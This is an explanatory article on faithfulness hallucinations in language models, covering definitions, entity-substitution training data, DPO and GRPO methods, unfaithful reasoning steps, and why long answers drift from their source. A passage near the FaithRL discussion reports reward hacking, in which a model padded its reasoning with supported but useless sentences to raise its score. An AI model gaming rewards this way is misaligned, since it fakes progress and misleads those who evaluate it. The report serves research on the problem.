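# Faithfulness hallucinations in long-form generation: why staying grounded in a given text is harder to train than in short-form question answering

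## What is a faithfulness hallucination, and what makes an answer short or long?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Users often give it a text to work from, such as an article to summarize, search results to answer a question from, or a table to put into sentences. This text is the *context*. A *faithfulness hallucination* is anything in the model's output that contradicts the context, or that a careful reader could not infer from it. Output without such material is *faithful*, or *grounded*.

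Researchers have workable ways to train models for faithfulness when the answer is a few words long. This is harder for paragraphs and summaries, and much of the difficulty is in finding something a grader can compare the answer with.

### Faithful is not the same as true

*Factuality* is agreement with the real world, and a sentence can be factual or faithful without being both. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with one row of patient data in *SCOPE*, a paper on training models to write faithfully from tables and documents. The row describes a 45-year-old man with a persistent cough and a diagnosis of pneumonia, and lists his treatment only as "Antibiotics". A sentence reporting that the man receives antibiotics is both faithful and factual, while one about a 21-year-old woman with a migraine is neither. Duong and colleagues mark a sentence saying that he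 receives amoxicillin as factual, because doctors commonly prescribe it for pneumonia, but unfaithful, because the table doesn't show which antibiotic he got.

"Factual" is a generous label here. The sentence fits general medical knowledge, but whether this man took amoxicillin can't be checked against the table or a textbook. Much of the reason such errors matter is that a doctor who reads the sentence later has no reason to suspect that the drug's name came from the model.

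In the remaining combination, an answer is faithful but false because the context itself is wrong. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, uses a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. When the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, "On Mars" is the faithful answer, and "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is true.

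Usage of "faithfulness" varies. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also counts an answer as unfaithful if it ignores the user's instruction (answering a question when the user asked for a translation of it) or contradicts its own reasoning (deriving 2x = 8 and concluding that x = 3). The training work on long answers mostly concerns the narrower question of whether the context supports the answer.

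### Contradictions and unsupported additions

An answer can be unfaithful by contradicting the given text or by adding something the text doesn't support. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with summaries of an article about vaccines. The article gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, and one summary contradicts it by giving 2021. The article also reports that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun, and another summary adds that China has started trials, which the article neither confirms nor rules out. A checker can expose a contradiction by finding the one line that refutes the claim, but has to go through the whole context to establish that a claim has no support.

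Many papers call the two kinds *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucinations, terms that cause a good deal of confusion. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes them by where the material comes from. The paper examines one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One model's summary of an article about the London mayoral race called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty, but nothing in it supports calling him a former mayor. This hallucination is intrinsic because the model misused the document's own material. Another model's summary dated the election to 2016. The year is correct, but the hallucination is extrinsic because the year appears nowhere in the article.

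Ji and colleagues redefined intrinsic hallucinations as statements that contradict the source, and extrinsic ones as statements that the source can neither support nor refute. Bang and colleagues then made a more important change. They count any inconsistency with the input as intrinsic, including unsupported additions, and reserve "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with the model's training data. The amoxicillin sentence is therefore extrinsic for Ji and colleagues and intrinsic for Bang and colleagues. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) combines both meanings of "extrinsic" in a single definition.

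*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that comparing results across hallucination benchmarks partly means comparing their definitions. To interpret a reported hallucination rate, a reader needs to know what the researchers compared the output with and whether they counted true additions against the model. The terms "contradiction" and "unsupported addition" are clumsier but less ambiguous.

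Researchers also disagree about whether every unsupported addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accepted background knowledge in a summary if it was true and improved the summary, but noted that the field had no consensus on this. Ji and colleagues found little tolerance for additions in summarization and in writing from tables, and more in open-ended conversation, where replies also have to be engaging. Some added descriptive detail improves a sports report but should be kept out of a summary of a medical record.

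### Knowledge conflict

The Olympics document is an example of a *knowledge conflict*, where the context points to one answer and the model's training to another. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model in such cases may contradict, ignore or distort the given text, while its answer still reads fluently.

Researchers deliberately test faithfulness with documents that contain falsehoods. If a document correctly places the Games in Paris and the model answers "Paris", the grader cannot tell whether the answer came from the document or from memory. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore take a true fact from a knowledge base, swap its answer for a similar but false one, and have another model write a passage around the false version. Only a model that uses the passage will give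 the expected answer. Whether users would want a model to repeat a document's falsehoods outside a test depends on the application, as Bang and colleagues concede.

Some faithfulness hallucinations add information without contradicting the source. The patient table is consistent with the idea that pneumonia patients receive amoxicillin, but it doesn't include that information. The model adds it from general knowledge.

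### One context, two tasks

Huang and colleagues give a short passage describing how the Nile starts in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and flows north through several countries to the Mediterranean Sea. Suppose one user asks which sea the river flows into, and another asks for a description of its course.

The first question has a *short-form answer*, "Mediterranean Sea", which is only a few words long and which a grader can compare with a known correct answer. The simplest comparison is *exact match*, which scores 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. This is crude, since "the Mediterranean" would score 0 unless the grader also accepted that variant. Si and colleagues also report a looser measure, which accepts any response that contains the known answer. Both measures work well enough for short answers and take almost no computation to run on thousands of examples.

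The second request calls for a *long-form answer*, one or more full sentences with many acceptable versions. Suppose the grader has one good version: "The Nile originates from the Great Lakes region of central Africa and flows into the Mediterranean." Exact match is useless here, because another good answer would almost never have the same wording. The looser measure also fails, because a description can contain the words "Mediterranean Sea" and be wrong about everything else.

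Counting the words a summary shares with a reference text is a poor way to grade its faithfulness. An unfaithful summary that Huang and colleagues give as an example gets the river's end right, at the Mediterranean, but places its source in "the mountain ranges of central Africa". Thirteen of the summary's fifteen words also occur in the faithful version. Another faithful summary could read, "Rising in central Africa's Great Lakes region, the river runs north to the Mediterranean Sea." It also has fifteen words, but only seven match, so word overlap ranks it well below the unfaithful one. The example is contrived, but Duong and colleagues note that scores based on a reference text are known to track faithfulness poorly.

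The alternative is to compare the output with the context, one piece at a time, without a reference answer. A *claim* is a single checkable statement extracted from a longer text. The unfaithful Nile summary claims that the river originates in mountain ranges in central Africa, which the passage contradicts, and that it flows into the Mediterranean, which the passage supports. A *checker* is a model that judges whether a context supports a sentence or claim. It replaces string comparison, but its judgements can be wrong.

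An evaluator must also combine the judgements into a score. If the score is the fraction of claims that have support, the Nile summary gets 0.5. Si and colleagues, who use a checker called MiniCheck, apply a stricter rule that counts the whole response as unfaithful if even one statement cannot be inferred from the context. Under that rule the summary scores 0, and so would a ten-claim report with one unsupported claim.

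### How long is "long"?

Four tasks account for most of the research on long-form faithfulness:

- *Summarization*, of news articles, chat conversations or medical papers.
- *Simplification*, in which the model rewrites a text in plainer language.
- *Table-to-text generation*, in which it puts structured data into prose, for instance the attributes of a restaurant or some highlighted cells in a Wikipedia table.
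- *Long-form question answering*, in which it answers from the context in full sentences.

A long-form report can run to hundreds of words, but many answers called "long-form" are only a sentence or two. XSum pairs each BBC article with a one-sentence summary. Maynez and colleagues, Duong and colleagues, and Si and colleagues all use it. Si and colleagues also give an example of their own format, in which the question is where Super Mario comes from. The short answer is "Japan" and the long answer is "Super Mario originated from Japan."

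A result for "long-form generation" may rest on outputs barely longer than a short answer. Maynez and colleagues argued that if models hallucinate in one-sentence summaries, they will surely do so in longer ones, which require the model to keep track of more material. That seems right, but a training method that prevents hallucinations in one-sentence summaries may not prevent them in a page of text.

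### Three ways to train a model

Three training methods recur throughout this research, and each needs a different kind of information about what a good answer is.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model on prompts paired with example answers that it should imitate. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the objective is the same next-token prediction used in pretraining, except that only the answer's tokens count. Each update makes the example answer a little more probable. The objective does not measure faithfulness separately, so the model learns to imitate whatever the examples contain. For example, the journalist's own summary of the London mayoral article includes the year 2016, which is not in the article. A model trained on this pair is trained to add a date from outside the text.

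*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, needs comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from *preference pairs*: two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. For the patient table, the better answer $y^+$ might be the sentence with "antibiotics" and the worse answer $y^-$ the one with "amoxicillin". (Duong and colleagues use the same method, with worse answers that they manufacture.) For a prompt $x$, training reduces the loss

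$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If the "antibiotics" sentence then becomes twice as probable and the "amoxicillin" sentence half as probable, the loss falls to about 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so it also falls if both answers become less probable, provided the worse one drops further.

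*Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, needs a score. It is a form of reinforcement learning: the model writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For each prompt the model produces a group of $G$ answers, and a reward function gives each a number $r_i$. The *advantage* of answer $i$ measures how far it stands above or below its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

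Suppose the model answers the question about which sea the Nile flows into four times: "Mediterranean Sea", "Red Sea", "Indian Ocean" and "Black Sea". Exact match gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training makes the correct answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable, while another term in the objective penalizes drift from the starting model. If two of the four answers had been correct, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so a correct answer counts for more when it is the only one. Lambert reports a dispute over whether to divide by the standard deviation, since doing so gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all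 are wrong.

If the model instead writes four paragraphs about the river's course and the reward is still exact match, all four score 0. No paragraph scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from the prompt, even if one paragraph was good. A checker could give the paragraphs different scores, but GRPO still assigns the same advantage to every token of an answer. If a paragraph has five supported sentences and one invented one, and the invented sentence pulls its score below the group average, training makes all six sentences less likely.

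## How are models trained to follow the context when the answer is a few words?

When answers are short, researchers can edit the context so that a model can answer correctly only by using it. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues developed a technique for this, called *entity substitution*, in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). A program replaces the answer, wherever it occurs in a passage, with a different name, date or number. According to *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), entity substitution became the most popular way to test how models handle knowledge conflicts.

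### One example from start to finish

Longpre and colleagues illustrate the technique with a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War. The accompanying passage says the country declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, so the correct answer is "Germany". The program recognizes Germany as a location, randomly picks another location, Taiwan, from the answers to other questions, and replaces every "Germany" in the passage with "Taiwan". The correct answer is now "Taiwan". The model receives the question and the edited passage, and exact match gives 1 for "Taiwan" and 0 for anything else. In the illustration, the model answers "Germany" and scores 0.

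As with the Olympics document, the false version shows whether a model read its answer in the passage or recalled it. The passage no longer mentions Germany, so a model that answers "Germany" must be relying on what it learned earlier. An answer of "Taiwan" almost certainly came from the passage, since the United States did not fight Taiwan in 1917.

The false answer needs to be plausible, so the program normally swaps a person for a person or a date for a date. Longpre and colleagues also tested nonsensical swaps, such as a passage in which the United Nations guards the gates of heaven. When a name replaced a date or number, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. A careful human reader would also doubt such a passage, so this result is weak evidence of poor reading comprehension.

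To measure how often a model falls back on memory, they take only the questions that it answers correctly with the original passage. They then compute a *memorization ratio*:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of edited passages for which the model still gives the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share for which it gives the substitute. If it gives the original answer 20 times out of 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%.

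The ratio excludes the 30 other answers, although many answers of this kind are also hallucinations. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such answers and found that nearly half were made up, with no basis in the passage. One edited passage said that "El Pollo Loco" (the crazy chicken) means "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird".

### From testing to training

The edited examples also work as training data. Longpre and colleagues trained T5, an early Google language model, on a large set of questions with retrieved passages. They then repeated the training with edited copies added, which made the training set about a quarter larger. The memorization ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on questions from the training set, and from 9.3% to 0.6% on questions about news articles from a different dataset.

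The model also became better at using ordinary, unedited passages. Its exact-match score rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on questions whose answers had never appeared in training, and from 21.4% to 25.8% on the news questions. The score fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions, presumably because the model relied less on memorized answers.

In reinforcement learning, the exact-match score can serve directly as the reward. *ReCon* (2026) does this with GRPO, on questions whose passages may contradict one another and the model's memory. In the war example, only "Taiwan" would earn a reward. CANOE, a method from Si and colleagues, also uses short questions about altered facts, but it aims to improve long answers too.

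### Context-DPO: a faithful answer against a stubborn one

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, used substitution to make preference pairs. They started from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. They chose subjects from heavily visited Wikipedia pages so that models were likely to have memorized the facts well.

One example from Bi and colleagues asks who is head of state in the footballer Bobby Moore's country of citizenship. Moore was in fact a citizen of the United Kingdom, whose head of state is Charles III. In the altered version, he is a citizen of the United States, whose head of state is Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician. To produce the altered text, GPT-4 first writes short descriptions containing the true facts, and a program then replaces the names. Bi and colleagues use this order because a model asked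 to write something false may ignore the instruction or contradict it.

Templates then turn the facts into two answers. The better answer follows the altered facts and concludes that the head of state is Komšić. The worse answer, which Bi and colleagues call "stubborn", follows the real facts and concludes that it is Charles III. Both answers have the same structure and style, so DPO teaches the model little besides which set of facts to use.

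Their test set, ConFiQA, has 18,000 questions in three equal parts. In one part, each question depends on a single fact, which has been altered. In the other two, each question depends on a chain of two to four facts, with one fact altered in one part and all of them altered in the other. The table shows the percentage of responses to the single-fact questions that gave the context's answer without negating it or also giving the real answer.

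| Model | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning on the better answers | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61.5 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.8 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

The models remained much weaker when every fact in a chain was false. On those questions, Llama2-7B rose from 38.8% to 52.7% and Qwen2-7B from 10.0% to 54.9%. On edited passages from a separate dataset that Longpre and colleagues had also used, all four models gave the substitute answer at least 88% of the time after DPO. Learning to follow false passages did little harm to the models' recall of facts, as their scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test without a passage moved by about two points at most.

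Supervised fine-tuning barely helped, and Bi and colleagues conclude that imitating faithful answers doesn't teach a general habit of following the context. I would not extend that conclusion to all imitation, since Longpre and colleagues nearly eliminated memorized answers with ordinary supervised training. The two experiments differ in the models, the form of the answers and much else, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. Bi and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test extensively on ordinary retrieved documents, most of which contain no planted falsehood.

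### Why the data is cheap, and how good the labels are

The labels are correct by construction because the program that made the swap already has the right answer, so nobody has to read the edited passage to find it. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) used an automatic pipeline to produce 99,094 training examples from two existing question sets, drawing replacements from a bank of 76,953 names and other entities. Substitution succeeded only 56.7% of the time, but failures matter little when there are plenty of source questions and a program can discard the failed attempts. Every example that the researchers audited passed their quality check.

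Longpre and colleagues had found more noise when they gave people the questions with edited passages and asked them to highlight the answers. When the original answer had been replaced with a random one of the same type, people highlighted the intended answer 82% of the time, compared with 91% for unedited passages. So much of the disagreement existed before any answer was replaced. People also judged the substitutes grammatical less often than the original answers (84% against 98%).

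In one ConFiQA example, the label is right but the passage is odd. The program replaced references to India to make the Indian film *Gully Boy* American. The result describes an "American Hindi-language musical drama film" that is "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai". The program evidently replaced the word "in" too, presumably because IN is also a country code for India. The question asks for the currency of the film's country of origin, and the altered facts still support the answer "United States dollar". But Mumbai and the Hindi language still point to the real country, and a user's documents would rarely contain this kind of contradiction.

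### Correct answers that exact match rejects

Exact match can badly understate how often a model follows the context. Before training, Llama2-7B gave the context's answer to 61.5% of ConFiQA's single-fact questions, yet its exact-match score was 0.5%. Bi and colleagues tried a prompt that attributed the passage to someone called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". Exact match rose to 54.7%, while the share of responses that followed the context rose only to 77.3%, so most of the gain in exact match must have come from a change in the form of the answers.

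*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) classified the correct answers that exact match rejected. About half (50.3%) expressed the reference answer in different words. Others gave a valid answer other than the reference, or were more or less specific than it.

Exact match can also reject a correct answer because it includes extra information. *CFMatch* (2024) includes a question about the role an actress played in the film *A Patch of Blue*, with the reference answer "Selina D'Arcy". The response "Elizabeth Hartman played the role of Selina D'Arcy" is correct, but exact match gives it 0. In a sample of answers on which automatic graders had disagreed, 52.4% were correct answers with added information.

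These errors are less serious for training than they look, because most of them reject good answers rather than accept bad ones, and researchers can instruct the model to put only the answer in a marked place. Training still loses some signal, and the model learns to answer tersely.

Entity substitution, however, depends on questions with one short answer. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives the example of a request to name three cities in Europe, which two people could answer correctly without naming any of the same cities. In such a case, the program has no single answer to find in the passage and replace.

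### Right answers from unsupported reasoning

Many current models write a series of reasoning steps, called a *chain of thought*, before their final answer. Exact match grades only the final answer, so a model can get full reward even when the context doesn't support its steps.

Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, built a test set to study such steps. Human annotators labelled 2,044 steps from 437 chains written by ten models. A step counts as faithful if the context supports or logically implies its claims. (Other research uses "faithful reasoning" to mean that the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.) Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. This share may differ in ordinary use, because Pham and colleagues chose chains on which automatic judges disagreed.

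In one case, a model is asked for the main international airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. The passages name his club, IF Brommapojkarna, but don't directly give its location. The model adds from memory that Bromma is a district of Stockholm and correctly answers "Stockholm Arlanda Airport". The added fact is true, but using it is unfaithful to the passages, and relying on memory in this way would produce a wrong answer whenever the remembered fact was false or out of date.

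Other cases are more benign. In a logic problem about a bicycle sale, the model first accepts an accusation of fraud, then corrects itself because the seller didn't know about the defect. The first step misreads the text, but the final answer is based on it.

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, found a larger gap in small reasoning models. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family on questions about news articles and used a larger model as the judge. The judge rated 67.4% of the final answers faithful, but only 6% of the reasoning chains free of unfaithful sentences. The second criterion is strict, since a chain fails if it has even one unfaithful sentence. When they counted only the sentences that most affected the answer, the figure was 39.1%.

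Training the model with GRPO, with a reward only for correct final answers, raised the share of faithful answers on these questions to 74.3%, but the share of fully faithful chains fell as training went on. Because GRPO doesn't credit tokens separately, a correct answer also reinforces any invented step that came before it. In another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, the share of faithful answers fell too, from an average of 90.1% to 81.8% over five datasets, while accuracy hardly changed.

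Pham and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found a smaller, less consistent effect. When models were rewarded only for the final answer, the share of faithful steps fell from 67.7% to 63.6% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 78.3% to 76.1% in an 8-billion-parameter one. In a 4-billion-parameter model it rose slightly, from 77.3% to 77.7%. Scoring with a second judge model showed the same pattern. Answer-only rewards can therefore make reasoning less faithful, but don't always.

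Both groups trained on ordinary passages, where a remembered fact usually agrees with the text and so earns the reward. With altered passages, answering from memory would sometimes fail, but only where the program had changed the fact the model recalled. I'm not aware that either paper tested this directly.

Unfaithful reasoning steps can matter even when the final answer is right. Nie and colleagues took reasoning chains that contained misreadings but still reached correct answers, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions designed to exploit those misreadings. The DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of the new questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%. These rates are much higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers kept the hardest of five candidate questions for each case.

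FaithRL grades the reasoning steps as well as the answer. If the answer is wrong, every step gets a reward of −1. If it is right, a checker called HHEM-2.1 compares each sentence with the context and gives it +1 if it is faithful and −1 if it isn't. When the checker finds an unfaithful sentence, the model also writes a new continuation from the text before that sentence. Both continuations follow the same text, so the training algorithm can use a difference in their rewards to locate where the reasoning went wrong.

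FaithRL reduced unfaithful sentences in the DeepSeek model's correctly answered news questions from 21.0% to 7.5%. Across the five datasets, 79.8% of the model's answers were faithful after FaithRL, compared with 77.3% after answer-only GRPO. The difference was larger for Qwen3-1.7B, with 91.5% compared with 81.8%. Pham and colleagues also rewarded faithful steps and got more of them at all three model sizes. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 74.6% of steps were faithful.

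Rewarding steps gave the model a new way to do *reward hacking*, which means raising its training score without improving at what the score is meant to measure. The DeepSeek model learned to pad its reasoning with supported but useless sentences. Asked which of two films had the older director, it kept restating who had directed each film. Nie and colleagues added penalties for repetition to discourage this. The checker is also imperfect, with a precision of 86% and a recall of 83% against human labels, so the reward is no longer guaranteed to be correct. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish whether the method works for long-form writing.

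## How do failures in long answers differ from failures in short ones?

When a short answer fails, the whole answer is usually wrong. For example, a model might answer "yellow" when the passage says a cat's eyes are green. A paragraph about the same cat can get the eyes right, get the coat wrong and leave out the point the user most needed.

*Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The question was how a Russian Blue cat differs from a British Blue, and the passages the model was given were almost entirely about Russian Blues. The model correctly reported that the Russian Blue has a double coat and green eyes. It added that the British Blue "typically has a single coat", which has no basis in the passages. It also wrote that British Blues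 may have yellow eyes or white patches, which are considered flaws in show cats, but the passages describe these as flaws in Russian Blues.

The answer also omits the only information the passages give about British Blues, which is that they are not a distinct breed but British Shorthairs with blue coats. A comparison needs information about both sides, but the passages covered little more than one, and the model filled the gap with an invented claim and a misplaced fact.

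### Omissions and misleading combinations

A long answer can be faithful, making no unsupported claims, and still omit important information. *Coverage* is how much of the necessary information an answer includes. It is rarely a separate problem for a short answer such as "Mediterranean Sea".

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five models to summarize the information on a particular subtopic in a set of news articles or conversations. As the number of documents rose from two to ten, the summaries captured less of the relevant information. The share of bullet points that matched nothing on the reference list changed much less, by about five percentage points for most models.

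That share reached 45% for news and 75% for conversations. Belem and colleagues call all of it hallucinated, which is misleading because it includes points that were off topic, redundant or too general. When they examined more than 700 points by hand, fabrication accounted for at most 9% of any model's errors on news articles. Subtle misrepresentation, such as turning one person's opinion into a general claim, accounted for 9% to 37%.

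Long answers can also combine supported pieces into an unsupported claim. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 model answers in which people marked the unsupported parts, includes an example. The source passage recommends having a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer merged the two, recommending weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures".

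A careful checker can catch the ultrasound error, because the combined claim is false by itself. A false impression created by the order of the claims is harder to catch. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They had GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write them up as a smooth story in the new order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

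FactScore, a widely used method that checks claims one at a time, scored 50.45 at telling the correct summaries from the altered ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The same underlying model scored 64.23 when it judged each summary as a whole, the best result of any existing evaluator in the test. Because these stories are artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often models mislead readers in this way by accident, but it does show that splitting an answer into claims can discard the information that makes the answer false.

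### How small error rates add up

Suppose each claim in an answer has probability $p$ of being supported, and that the claims are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Two claims are then both supported with probability $p \times p$, three with probability $p \times p \times p$, and for $n$ claims

$$P(\text{no unsupported claim}) = p^n$$

The table gives the chance that a whole answer is faithful.

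| Support per claim | 1 claim | 5 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

If the source text supports 95% of a model's claims and errors are independent, 95% of its one-claim answers will be free of unsupported material, but only about 36% of its 20-claim answers will be. To raise that share to 90%, the model would need to support about 99.5% of its claims. It could also raise the share by making fewer claims per answer, which matters a good deal when the share is used as a training reward.

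In practice, errors aren't independent; they cluster. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with every claim supported, and half are hard, with 90% of claims supported. The average is still 95%, but about 56% of 20-claim answers are now fully faithful, because the errors are concentrated in the hard half.

The human labels in RAGTruth show clustering of this kind. Annotators marked 1,010 unsupported passages in the answers that Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, gave to 989 questions. If these passages had been scattered at random, about 633 answers would have contained at least one, but only 510 did. This is unsurprising, since some questions are harder than others and some answers are longer. The formula is useful as a rough guide, but it tends to understate how many long answers are entirely faithful.

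### Less faithful towards the end

The formula also gives every claim the same chance of being unsupported. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unsupported claims are more common in some parts of a summary than in others.

Four models summarized Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. For each article, they had to write a short summary of 100 to 200 words and a long one of up to 30% of the article's length, which meant 1,600 to 2,000 words for the longest articles. The models often missed these targets. For articles of 7,000 tokens, for example, Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries averaged 834 words, although the requested minimum was 1,400.

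A language model then split each sentence into claims. A checker from the HHEM family, which FaithRL also uses, scored each claim against each piece of the source and kept the highest score. Yang and colleagues divided every summary into five equal-length parts and averaged the scores in each. Their "sensitivity" measure, as reported in their tables, is the average of the first four parts minus the last, multiplied by 100. A positive number means the ending is less faithful than the rest.

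In the main results table, the faithfulness score for Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of 8,000-token articles falls 15 points, from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. The last part scores 10.8 points below the average of the other four. However, an appendix table lists the same row of numbers under GPT-4o mini and gives Llama 0.74 and 0.67, so one of the tables seems to be mislabelled. Faithfulness falls under either labelling, but Llama's drop may be about 7 points rather than 15.

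The decline also appeared when Llama summarized US government reports and scientific papers from arXiv and PubMed. In all four collections and at all eight article lengths, the last part scored below the average of the first four. Niu and colleagues' human annotators also marked more unsupported material towards the end of news summaries and answers to questions, so the pattern isn't just an artifact of one automatic checker.

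Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem gets worse in long summaries, but the results in their appendix are more mixed. The table below averages the gap over the eight article lengths, using the appendix's labels.

| Model | Gap in short summaries | Gap in long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.8 | 0.7 |

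Mistral 7B is the exception that Yang and colleagues discuss most. In its long summaries, the ending was at least as faithful as the rest at six of the eight article lengths, and the opening often scored lowest. But its short summaries became less faithful at the end, except for those of the shortest articles. If length alone caused the decline, it should appear in Mistral's long summaries rather than its short ones.

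The gap doesn't grow steadily with length in the other models either. Llama's was 10.0 points for 2,000-token articles, where the prompt asked for 400 to 500 words, and 9.0 points for 8,000-token articles, where the prompt asked for four times as many. GPT-4 separately judged Llama's long summaries sentence by sentence, and the faithfulness score showed no overall decline. It was 83.3% for the shortest articles and 86.8% for the longest. A claim's position relative to the end therefore seems to matter more than the number of words before it.

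Long answers may become less accurate toward the end partly because endings contain different material. Belem and colleagues found that later bullet points were generally less accurate than earlier ones, except that accuracy rose across the first three because models often opened with broad remarks. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash also tended to finish with one or two "takeaway" points, which generalize beyond any single sentence in the source. Such a point may be unfaithful, or it may draw fairly on several passages and get a low score because the checker compares it with only one passage at a time.

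To test whether summaries naturally become less faithful as they go on, Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news articles in the same way. The human summaries' scores dipped in the middle and recovered, while Llama's fell below 0.6 in the final segment, so the decline isn't inherent to summarization. The comparison doesn't show whether the models use the source less reliably as a summary goes on or simply tend to end with loose generalizations, which the human writers did not.

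### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's next word depends on everything it has written so far, so an early mistake becomes part of its own input. For example, a model that has wrongly written that the British Blue has a single coat might then say that the cat needs little brushing. If errors propagate like this, they should be more common later in an answer.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested this explanation and two competing ones. They had GPT-4o write biographies with no source text and checked the claims against Wikipedia and Google results. Their experiments therefore measure whether claims are true, not whether a given text supports them. The share of true claims fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones.

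Error propagation explained little of this fall. A false claim made the next claim only slightly more likely to be false (a correlation of about 0.1), and the effect was gone by the claim after that. Zhao and colleagues also planted errors in the opening sentence, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. When GPT-4o continued from the altered opening, the accuracy of the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy over the whole remainder rose from 90.8% to 91.2%. This is a weak test, though, since little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth.

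Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, studied errors with more obvious consequences, using 111 answers to obscure factual questions in which the model had made a false claim and then built on it. When they corrected the claim and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, which looks like strong evidence that early errors cause later ones.

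However, replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well. Whether the early claim was true made no detectable difference, perhaps because the models had so little accurate information about these subjects. When given the question again by itself, they answered correctly in only 2 of 111 attempts. The study had also selected answers in which further claims followed a mistake, so almost any new continuation was likely to contain fewer errors. This experiment, too, measured truth without a source text.

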